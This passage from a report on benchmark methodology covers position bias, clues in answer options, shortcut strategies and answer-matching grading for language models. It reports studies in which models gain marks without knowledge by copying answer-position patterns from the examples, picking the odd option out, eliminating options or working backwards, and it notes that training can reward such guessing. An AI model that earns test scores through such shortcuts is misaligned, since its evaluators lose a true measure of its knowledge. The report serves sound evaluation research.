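|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

In English the bias is much smaller than it was in 2023, when Llama 30B had a gap of 27 points. Asking models to reason reduces it further for most of them, although Zheng and colleagues found that this helped GPT-3.5 very little. Results in the other languages are less reassuring, with GPT-5.2 showing a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, larger than GPT-3.5's gap in English.

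Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two models made by one company. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias with thinking turned on, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias even without it.

Thinking can also help a model exploit a pattern in the positions. Nowak and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and their options out of random words, and arbitrarily marked one option correct in each. No knowledge could help with these questions, so accuracy should be about 25 percent. Each prompt began with five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the correct answer to a given position, they moved it in the examples too. Some of the 13 open models then scored above 95 percent, and none averaged below 40. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the examples in its reasoning and worked out the answer from them. Following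 the examples is a sensible way to answer a meaningless question, and it differs from a built-in preference for a letter, but it earns marks without knowledge of the subject. When the researchers replaced the letter labels with dashes and had the models write out their answers in full, several models fell close to 25 percent, though others stayed near 50.

A model can still prefer certain positions when the gap on an ordinary test is small. Ovcharov hid the questions and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B on 59 percent of items and A on 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12 percent right when the correct answer came first and 65 percent when it came last. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often. Hiding the question leaves a model with less evidence, so its prior preferences decide more of the answers, and gaps this large would not appear on questions it can answer. These gaps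 are a better guide to how a model answers when it has little idea, which is when a tester most needs its lack of knowledge to show up as wrong answers.

### What a balanced answer key protects

Favouring a letter does not raise a model's score if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Suppose a model ignores the content and chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄. It scores *q*₁ when all the correct answers are at A, *q*₂ when they are all at B, and so on. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the average over the four positions is 25 percent, however strong the preference.

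If the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters, a preference for one letter can raise a model's score above chance. In a set of 8,128 questions from the Ukrainian examination, 29 percent of the correct answers were at A. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92 percent of the time and scored 29.2 percent. Ovcharov calculates that its preference for certain positions would have produced a score of 28.7 percent by itself. Anyone who compared the model's score with the 25 percent expected from random guessing would conclude that it had got some information from the options.

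In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 899 questions from Chilean teacher examinations, where the correct answers were spread roughly evenly across the positions. They also ran the test four more times on some of the models, swapping the correct answer into each position in turn. Some of these models did worse when the answer was at D, but the average of the four runs was very close to the score from the original order.

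Some testers go further and put correct answers more often in the positions a model is less likely to choose. SCOPE, the method of Jeong and colleagues, first measures a model's preferences with prompts that ask it to choose between meaningless options. It then puts the correct answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to the model's preference for it. This overcorrects, because with the priors in the worked example, a model that chose by preference alone would score 22.9 percent instead of 25. Jeong and colleagues put the equivalent figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.4 percent, so the usual correction for guessing would no longer apply. They also moved every correct answer to Claude 3 Haiku's least preferred position, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 67.0 to 53.3 percent. The drop shows how much position can affect this model's score, but 53.3 percent is no better an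 estimate of its knowledge than its score would be with every correct answer in its most preferred position.

Another result from Jeong and colleagues looks like a fault in the scoring. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6 percent normally, 67.1 without labels, 64.6 with the options shuffled, and 23.8 with both changes. They take the last figure as the model's true level of knowledge, but the program more likely lost track of which option was correct. Neither change alone lowered the score much, and three other models also fell to about 25 percent, including one that had scored 84.9.

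Even when the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model's preference for particular letters can change its individual answers. When Zheng and colleagues applied PriDe to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its MMLU score rose by only 0.3 points, from 64.0 to 64.3 percent, but its answer changed on 9.7 percent of the questions. Of those changes, 32 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one, 30 percent did the reverse, and the rest swapped one wrong answer for another. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out over the whole test, but they cannot be relied on to cancel for one particular question, or for a dozen questions about one dangerous procedure.

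A letter preference can also lower a model's score even when the answer key is balanced. If *x* is the correct content in the worked example, a model without a letter preference would get the question right in all four orders. The biased model gets it right in two, wrong in one and has a tie in the other. A balanced key ensures that a preference gives no advantage on pure guesses, but a model with weak evidence for the right answer can still score below what that evidence would support.

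### When a model writes the test

Language models now write many multiple-choice questions, and they don't spread the correct answers evenly across positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions on school subjects and news articles, and five models that can process images write questions about pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models used D too rarely. About a third of the correct answers in Gemini 3 Pro's school questions would have to move to a different position to make the distribution even.

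Removing the labels worsened the imbalance, because the models then put the correct answer first more often. Asking for a balanced distribution reduced it, especially with thinking models. DeepSeek's thinking model and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even spread on the news and picture questions, but smaller models still did not.

The position of the correct answer seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal states while the models were writing the question, and it predicted the correct answer's position better than chance. To test whether these states influence the position, they took 200 questions for which a small Llama model had put the answer at A, and added to its internal states the average difference between "B" and "A" questions. This moved the answer to B in up to 22 percent of cases, compared with 8 to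 10 percent for random changes of the same size. It sometimes changed the question too, so that one about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent. The intervention therefore did not isolate a plan for the answer's position, and the experiment did not directly test how a model chooses a letter when it takes a test.

An uneven answer key distorts scores when it matches the letter preferences of the model taking the test. Suppose a model-written test has 40 percent of its correct answers at B and 10 percent at D. A model that knows nothing and always picks B scores 40 percent, which the standard correction for guessing converts to an estimate that it knows 20 percent of the answers. A model that always picks D scores 10 percent, or −20 after correction. Shuffling the options after the test is written solves this and takes almost no effort, as long as no option refers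 to another by letter or position.

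## Picking the right option without knowing the answer

Shuffling the options doesn't remove any clues in their wording. A student who has forgotten the chemistry behind an exam question may still notice that one answer looks unlike the other three. Language models can use such clues too, and on some tests they score far above chance when given the options but not the question.

### Four routes to the answer

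The crudest method is to pick the odd one out. A science question in ARC asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options. The model chose the engine, which is correct, on the grounds that everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

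An option's length or wording can also hint that it is correct. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) looked at the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The longest option was correct in 42 percent of the questions, and options such as "All of the above" were usually correct.

Eliminating wrong options takes some knowledge of the subject, but less than the question is supposed to test. If the options are four food chains, a model that knows that spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice can discard two of them without seeing the question.

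Working backwards means trying out the options. Most people would struggle to solve *x*³ − 2*x* = 21, but if the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, anyone who can multiply will soon find that 3 works. They need to be able to check an answer, but they don't need to know how to solve the equation.

A model can also infer the hidden question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that. Both methods give the right answer, but the second requires knowing something about recycling.

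### Accuracy with the question hidden

A model's choice-only accuracy is its score when it sees the options but not the question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, this score would equal the guessing rate.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark came with separate training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the results in percent. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare.

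| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Classifier | Classifier, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the classifier saw neither the images nor the questions. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag questions chosen to remove clues in the options. Models given just the options in a prompt score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag.

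Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 23 percent to 41 percent when it saw only the options. The trained classifier had seen the correct answers to part of the benchmark, so it could learn the habits of the people and programs that wrote it. A model that takes the test in the ordinary way doesn't have this opportunity. The classifier's score therefore measures how much information the options contain. Chandak and colleagues call it a lower bound, because a better classifier might find more.

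Models can find many clues in the answer options even without being trained to look for them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without dangerous biology texts, gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. All three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32 percent. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the models was Llama 3.3, chosen because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. Models score much lower on the remaining questions, but the missing clues may not explain the whole drop, because questions that three models can answer from the options alone may also be easier in other ways.

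### Why model-written distractors can leak more

HellaSwag had the highest choice-only accuracy that Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber knew of. They think the likely reason is that people wrote its correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors. A classifier that can tell human writing from machine writing can therefore find the correct answer without understanding the choices. They recommend that the same author write the correct answer and the distractors, from the same source and by the same method.

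MMLU-Pro mixes authors in a similar way. In a typical ten-option question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote six of the distractors. A classifier that recognised the model's style perfectly could rule those out and choose among the remaining four options. The actual classifier scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, close to its 39 percent on MMLU, where questions have only four options. That is about what one would expect if it worked this way. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation, and MMLU-Pro also has questions from other sources, so the match may be a coincidence.

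Good distractors are also hard to write. *BenchMarker* used language models to check questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. The models found implausible distractors in 7 percent of MMLU's questions and 17 percent of MMLU-Pro's, and more than one correct answer in 10 percent of MMLU's and 22 percent of MMLU-Pro's. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors is "does not change", which is marked wrong even though it's correct. The checkers agreed with human annotators only about 80 percent of the time, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that model-written distractors can raise or lower scores.

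Human-written tests have clues too. MMLU's questions come largely from real exams, and the classifier still beat chance on them by 14 points.

### Whether models use the clues

A classifier that can find the answer from the options alone doesn't show that a model given the question does the same. The model may be able to answer without the question but still use it when it's available.

The dispute over TruthfulQA shows how hard this is to settle. The benchmark tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It began as a free-response test, and many of its reference answers paraphrased each other so that graders would recognise different wordings. When these answers became multiple-choice options, several wrong options often had nearly the same meaning, so the correct one stood out.

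Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, turned this into a procedure. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the answers without the question and had it find those that did not logically imply another answer. If one option is "You will get arthritis in both hands" and another is "You will get arthritis", the first cannot be the only correct answer, because the second would then also be correct. Gemini also identified the odd ones out. A program then chose at random from whichever of the two sets was smaller. The procedure would score 79.6 percent if carried out perfectly, but in practice it scored 66.6 percent.

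The creators responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans and colleagues, 2025), which has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in form and length where possible. They argued that models had not been exploiting the flaw much, because scores on the old and new versions correlated strongly and nearly every model did better on the new one. They reasoned that a model that relied on the extra options should have done worse without them. The correlation is decent evidence, but the higher scores are weaker evidence because random guessing gets 50 percent on the new version and less than half that on the old one, which had four or five incorrect answers per question.

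The new version also has clues, as the classifier's 83 percent score indicates. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of fifteen datasets, removed the answer pairs that most helped a classifier based on surface features, and that classifier fell to near chance only after 314 of the 790 pairs were gone.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone. They searched six common-sense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's correct answer was already a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, which might be "the sun" and "the rain", so that each option was correct for one question. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times, so it gets one question right and the other wrong.

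A model that ranks high because of clues in the options should rank lower on these 820 items. None of the 12 open models did. The Kendall correlation between their rankings on the original questions and on the new items was 0.88 when the prompt included five worked examples and 0.91 when it included ten. These values correspond to about four and three of the 66 pairs of models changing order, respectively.

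This is good evidence that clues did not determine the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the size of the scores, since all twelve models could have gained ten points from the options and kept the same order. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, before companies trained models to reason at length.

*BenchMarker* flagged questions that leading models could answer from the options alone, even though they guessed the hidden question wrongly, which suggests that they had used a shortcut. Ten models then answered the questions from twelve benchmarks in the ordinary way. They got 77 percent of both the flagged and the unflagged questions right, so the shortcuts brought no visible benefit overall. The flagged questions may be harder in other respects, which would hide a benefit. On SuperGPQA, however, the models got 53 percent of the flagged questions right and 47 percent of the others.

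### Measuring exploitation

A more direct approach is to compare a model's scores with and without the answer options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (Raman and colleagues, ICML 2026) did this for 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Its main test conditions differ in what the model sees and when.

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Free response | Sees the question, reasons, and writes an answer |
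| Ordinary multiple choice | Sees the question and options, reasons, and picks an option |
| Two-stage | Sees the question, reasons and answers, then sees the options and picks one |
| Choice-only | Sees the options, reasons, and picks one |

In further versions, the researchers sometimes replaced the correct answer with "none of the above". They also left out questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following…".

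Some gain from seeing the options is inevitable, because a model that can't solve a question can at least guess. If that were the only gain, the formula behind the correction for guessing would give the expected accuracy of a model on questions with *k* options as *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*, where *f* is its free-response accuracy. The measure of exploitation is the amount by which the actual multiple-choice accuracy *a* exceeds this:

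exploitation = *a* − [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*].

Suppose a model scores 90 percent with four options and 60 percent without them. If it guessed at random on the 40 percent it couldn't answer without options, its expected accuracy would be 60 + 40/4 = 70 percent. Its exploitation is therefore 90 − 70 = 20 points, and guessing accounts for the other 10 points of the gap. Here *f*, the score without options, comes from a separate test, whereas the correction for guessing infers it from the multiple-choice score.

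Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write the answer without options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. Nearly every model also gained more from the options than it would have by guessing on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer. OpenAI's o3 is hard to assess because it already got 77.3 percent without options. Guessing on the rest of a four-option test would raise that to about 83 percent, so o3 could gain at most 17 more points by exploiting the options.

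Models sometimes calculate a slightly wrong answer and then pick the nearest option. This explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. It was much more common in some other models, explaining 86 percent of such cases for Gemma 3 12B. Reasoning models may have learned subtler methods during training. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that rewarding a model for correct multiple-choice answers can also reward guessing and elimination.

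Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to models' free-response performance when the models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose immediately. This suggests that much of the gain in multiple-choice scores comes from reasoning about the options.

A second measure is meant to isolate what a model gains by using the question and the options together. It takes the difference between ordinary and two-stage accuracy and subtracts how far above chance the model scores from the options alone. Suppose a model scores 90 percent in the ordinary format, 72 percent in the two-stage format, and 35 percent with the question hidden. With four options, chance is 25 percent, so the result is (90 − 72) − (35 − 25) = 8 points. The two-stage figure counts a question as correct if the model was right either in its own words or in its final choice, because some models answered correctly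 and then picked the wrong option. Raman and colleagues found a positive result for all but one of the models they could test this way.

Balepur and Rudinger had already raised an objection that applies to that subtraction. A model that can get 10 points above chance from the options alone may get those points another way when it also has the question. If so, the measure subtracts too much, and the figure in the example could be as high as 18.

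Errors in marking the free responses could also inflate the gap. The program that Raman and colleagues describe compared numbers after rounding and checked whether formulas were equivalent. Rules like these can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, which is not a risk when the model only has to choose an option. Suppose the model that scored 60 percent had answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, but the program rejected some of those answers. Its expected accuracy would then be 65 + 35/4 = 73.75 percent, and its exploitation would be 16.25 points instead of 20. Answer matching, in which another model compares the meaning of the response with the correct answer, should make fewer such errors.

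"Exploitation" is also a loaded name, because it covers everything left over in the formula. That can include cases where the options show the model what units or level of detail the test's author wanted, or remind it of something it knows but failed to recall.

### Taking the correct answer away

Working backwards succeeds only if the correct answer is listed. Raman and colleagues therefore replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in a quarter of the questions.

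With the question hidden and "none of the above" added as an option, most models fell closer to chance. Reasoning models' lead over the others shrank to 5.3 points, from 12.6 when the correct answer was always listed. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the others, and their written reasoning often treated the item as a trick question to which that is the usual answer. Their smaller lead may partly reflect this habit as well as the loss of clues.

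When models had seen the question, removing the correct answer lowered most scores by 2 to 15 points. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" in 58 percent of the cases where the correct answer was missing, and a distractor in the other 42 percent. It wrongly chose "none of the above" in only 6 percent of the remaining cases, so it did not favor the new option in general. Some of the distractors it chose probably matched wrong answers it had reached by itself, since test authors design distractors to match the mistakes people make.

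Models are also more willing to reject every option when the list includes a way to do so. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the correct answers from some questions about long articles. When "none of these" was one of the options, Qwen3-32B still chose a wrong option for 52 percent of these questions. When only the instructions said it could answer "none", it chose a wrong option for 78 percent. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 10 and 12 percent. A "none of the above" test therefore measures both a model's knowledge and its readiness to give that answer, and the wording affects weaker models much more.

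### Harder distractors

Test writers can add more distractors or write better ones, but Raman and colleagues concluded that harder distractors do not reliably stop models from exploiting the answer options. They compared models' accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when the models saw only the options, and corrected the scores for guessing. Most models without special training in reasoning scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but they still scored 5 to 10 percent after the correction, and two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

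This seems to conflict with the results of Chandak and colleagues, whose classifier got much more information about the right answer from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The results probably differ because the classifier could learn from examples what GPT-4 Turbo's distractors look like, while a model without that training has to rely on clues it already recognises. The new distractors may have removed some of those clues and added others that a model can only spot after training.

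Eltahir and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder without writing new options. They take several questions about the same text or topic, put all their options in a single list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions give a list of 20. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 1,000 attempts in the ordinary format and once in 1.9 million with the pooled list. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, as long as no other option on the list is also correct. They therefore attribute any drop in accuracy to questions the model had previously got right by eliminating wrong options.

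On the questions about long articles, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4 to 46.7. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 1 point, but Gemma 4 26B lost 21. The length of the list did not cause these drops. When the researchers replaced the distractors with correct answers to questions about other articles, every model did at least as well as in the ordinary format.

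The drop suggests that weaker models owe more of their scores to having only a few alternatives to consider. It doesn't measure elimination alone, because a new distractor can also mislead a model that never eliminated anything. The strongest model's losses were small compared with the gaps that Raman and colleagues found, but the two experiments measure different things. The pooled list still contains the correct answer to each question, so a model can still recognise it or work backwards from it. Eltahir and colleagues also turned thinking off where they could, whereas Raman and colleagues found the largest gains in models that reasoned about the options.

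### What models write when the question is missing

A model's written reasoning gives some idea of how it picks an answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without written reasoning. When the models could see the question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When they saw only the options, it did so in only 15, and the gains were usually smaller. All the models still beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC that way.

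The most worrying results are for SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, without reasoning, scored almost as well with the question hidden as with it shown. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so these models could use the question when they were allowed to reason.

The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models that had answered ARC questions from the options alone. Half of the answers were correct. Sometimes the models relied on shallow clues, as when one chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to guess the question. Shallow clues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

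When a model picked the right option, its guess at the question had the same meaning as the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it picked a wrong option. For MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. *BenchMarker* uses such guesses to separate shortcuts from more legitimate methods. By majority vote, three leading models answered 83 percent of its TruthfulQA questions correctly from the options alone. After *BenchMarker* excluded the questions that the models had guessed, only 6 percent remained as evidence of shortcuts.

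That may be too generous to the models. A model could choose the odd one out and then invent a question to fit, and the invented question would often be right because the chosen answer was right. The model may also have memorized the original question. *BenchMarker* found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA questions online, and a model trained on those pages might reconstruct a question from its options without much inference. None of the guesses in *Test-Time Reasoners* repeated a question word for word, but the researchers say they cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

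The researchers checked whether the reasoning matched the answers. Models mostly kept the same answer when they wrote out their reasoning, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from that reasoning more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers planted clues in the options, such as duplicates, the models mentioned them. These results make it less likely that the reasoning had no bearing on the answer, but a model could pass all three checks and still have chosen its answer before writing any reasoning.

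## Written answers graded against a reference

A model can't exploit the options if it never sees them. But when it writes its own answer, someone has to decide whether that answer is right, however unexpected the wording. For a long time, this difficulty in marking was the main reason to avoid written answers. Chandak and colleagues argue that language models given the correct answer can now do the marking cheaply and about as reliably as people.

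### How answer matching works

Answer matching reuses the questions from a multiple-choice test. The tester first removes questions that have more than one right answer or that nobody could answer without the options, such as "Which of the following is true?". The model under test sees each remaining question without its options and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, compares this answer with the correct option, which serves as the reference. The score is the share of answers that match.

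Under the matcher's instructions, a response matches the reference if it contains at least as much information, in any wording. For example, "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" doesn't match the reference "Labrador". Numbers must agree to within 1 percent. The matcher must not consider whether the response is correct.

That last instruction distinguishes a matcher from a judge model, which is given the question and the response but no reference. A judge has to recall or work out the answer, so judging can be almost as hard as taking the test. Because a matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit, a small model can mark the answers of a model with far more knowledge.

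Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking it directly. If a question asks for a network of points and lines that contains a loop, anyone can check a drawing for a loop, but there are endless correct drawings, and very few would match the one in the answer key. Chandak and colleagues recommend matching for questions with one right answer, or with several that the answer key can list, and suggest other methods for translations, summaries, proofs and computer code.

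### Scott's pi

To compare marking methods, the researchers checked each method's verdict on every question against a trusted verdict on the model's written answer. The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the two verdicts agree, but a useless method can score well on it. If a model gets 70 percent of the questions right, a program that marks every answer correct will agree with the trusted verdict 70 percent of the time.

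Scott's pi removes the agreement that would arise by chance. If one method marks a share *p* of the answers correct, the other marks a share *q* correct, and they agree on a share *P*ₒ of the questions, then

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₑ = ((*p* + *q*)/2)² + (1 − (*p* + *q*)/2)².

*P*ₑ is how often two markers would agree if each marked answers correct at random, at the average of the two markers' actual rates of marking answers correct. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

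Suppose a multiple-choice test marks 80 of 100 questions correct, and free-response grading marks 50 correct, all of them among the 80. The methods agree on 70 questions, the 50 that both mark correct and the 20 that both mark wrong, so *P*ₒ is 0.70. The average of the two rates of correct answers is 0.65, so *P*ₑ is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. Pi is then (0.70 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or about 0.34.

If two methods mark 80 and 50 out of 100 questions correct, they must disagree on at least 30, so pi cannot be higher than 0.34. A low pi can therefore arise just because one test is easier than the other. But pi can also be low when the scores are identical. If both methods mark 50 questions correct but only 35 of those are the same questions, the methods agree on 70 questions in total, and pi is 0.40.

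### Results on mathematics problems

The first comparison used the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so the trusted verdicts required no human markers. The problems also have a multiple-choice version. The table shows how well each method's verdicts agreed with the trusted verdicts on written answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

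| Marking method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option-likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

The small Qwen3 model graded answers far more accurately with the reference than DeepSeek-V3 did without it, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many.

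In 85 percent of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and the trusted verdict, the model chose the right option for a problem it had got wrong in writing. Blind guessing could not have lowered pi so far. A model that could write correct answers to half the problems and guessed among four options on the rest would score 62.5 percent on multiple choice, with a pi of about 0.75.

When options are judged separately, the model sees the stem with one option at a time and says whether that option is correct. It gets the mark only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. It scored about 50 percent this way, compared with about 52 percent for its written answers as marked by a matcher. But a pi of 0.43 at these scores means that the two formats gave different results on roughly 28 percent of the problems. The differences in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so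 this format can estimate the model's average score on written answers but can't reliably show which problems it can solve.

Option-likelihood scoring had almost no relation to the written answers, though mathematics is an unfavourable test for it. These problems take several lines of working, and the method only reads the probability of each option, so the model cannot write out its working. The method might do better on questions that only require recalling a fact.

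### Human markers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

Most subjects have no program that can check a written answer, so two members of the team marked responses by hand. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, which came with responses from four models. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one right answer.

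DeepSeek-V3 first rated the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and kept 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. In a sample of 800 of these, balanced across subjects, only 493 satisfied both human markers. If that sample is typical, only a little over a quarter of MMLU-Pro is suitable for answer matching. On GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions passed. The MMLU-Pro filtering removed many questions in law, history and psychology but tended to keep those with numerical answers, so the filtered test has a different mix of subjects as well as fewer questions.

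On the remaining questions, the best matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference agreed with the humans less, and multiple choice agreed less still. In more than 80 percent of their errors, two strong judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, accepted responses that the humans had rejected.

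The human markers were not experts in every subject, so they compared each response with the reference instead of judging it from scratch. Their verdicts are good evidence that matchers compare answers much as people do, but not that the references are right. Measuring agreement with these verdicts also slightly favours matchers over judges, because the matchers and the humans were doing the same task.

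Scores on the filtered GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points across the models when the options were removed, and the best model in this 2025 comparison got 60 percent without them. Blind guessing accounts for part of the fall, since guessing on the questions it couldn't answer would raise that model's score from 60 to about 70 percent. If it scored above 80 percent with the options, at least another 10 points would come from clues, elimination, working backwards or recognizing the right answer, but we can't tell from the size of the fall how much each contributed.

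### Rankings and costs

Multiple choice can change the order in which models rank, as well as make a test easier. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models under multiple choice and answer matching, and some of the rankings changed significantly. On MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably when they had to write their answers. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell. Several small commercial models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that these models rose because the companies tune them for conversation, which is plausible, though they did not test it. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings.

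Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and every model wrote more when given the options. Models typically solved the problem first and then compared their result with the options. If none matched, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

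A question about the total change in entropy when a gas slowly expands shows how this happens. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B left out the surroundings and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. When given the options, it wrote a longer reply but made the same mistake. Its result wasn't among the options, so it chose the nearest one, 3.2.

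The cost comparison covers only the models' computation. A new test would also need people to check, once, which questions work without options.

### Chatbots and the news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about news the BBC had published that day in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, each with five options. The main test ran for two weeks in February 2026. On 6 April, the researchers gave the chatbots 150 new questions, both with and without the options, and obtained 850 pairs of answers.

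The chatbots got 86.9 percent right when given the answer options. Without the options, they got between 70.2 and 71.1 percent, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Blind guessing on the questions they couldn't answer in writing would have added about 6 points, which leaves roughly 10 points of the gap unexplained.

The gap was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. It also varied by language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. Each language had 25 questions, so a 32-point gap is a difference of eight answers, and the figures for single languages are rough. The three markers all agreed on 94.7 percent of the responses, but people have not yet checked their verdicts.

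All six chatbots could search the web, so the gap measures how much the options help a system that can look things up, not the difference between recognising and recalling facts stored in a model. In the February test, one question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 found the number of licences and an old population figure, calculated about 6.05 per 100 people, and picked "6,240 per 100,000" as the closest option. That option was correct, but a written answer of 6.05 would fail the 1 percent rule that Chandak and colleagues used.

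With search switched off, the chatbots scored 31 to 46 points lower on the February questions from the US and Canada service. They still got 51 to 61 percent right, or 39 to 51 percent after the usual correction for guessing, although the events happened after their training ended. Some questions were about older facts that had come up in the news, such as the audience of a 1990s television series. For the rest, the chatbots had to infer the most plausible option from background knowledge, and the correction formula counts every correct inference as knowledge of the fact.

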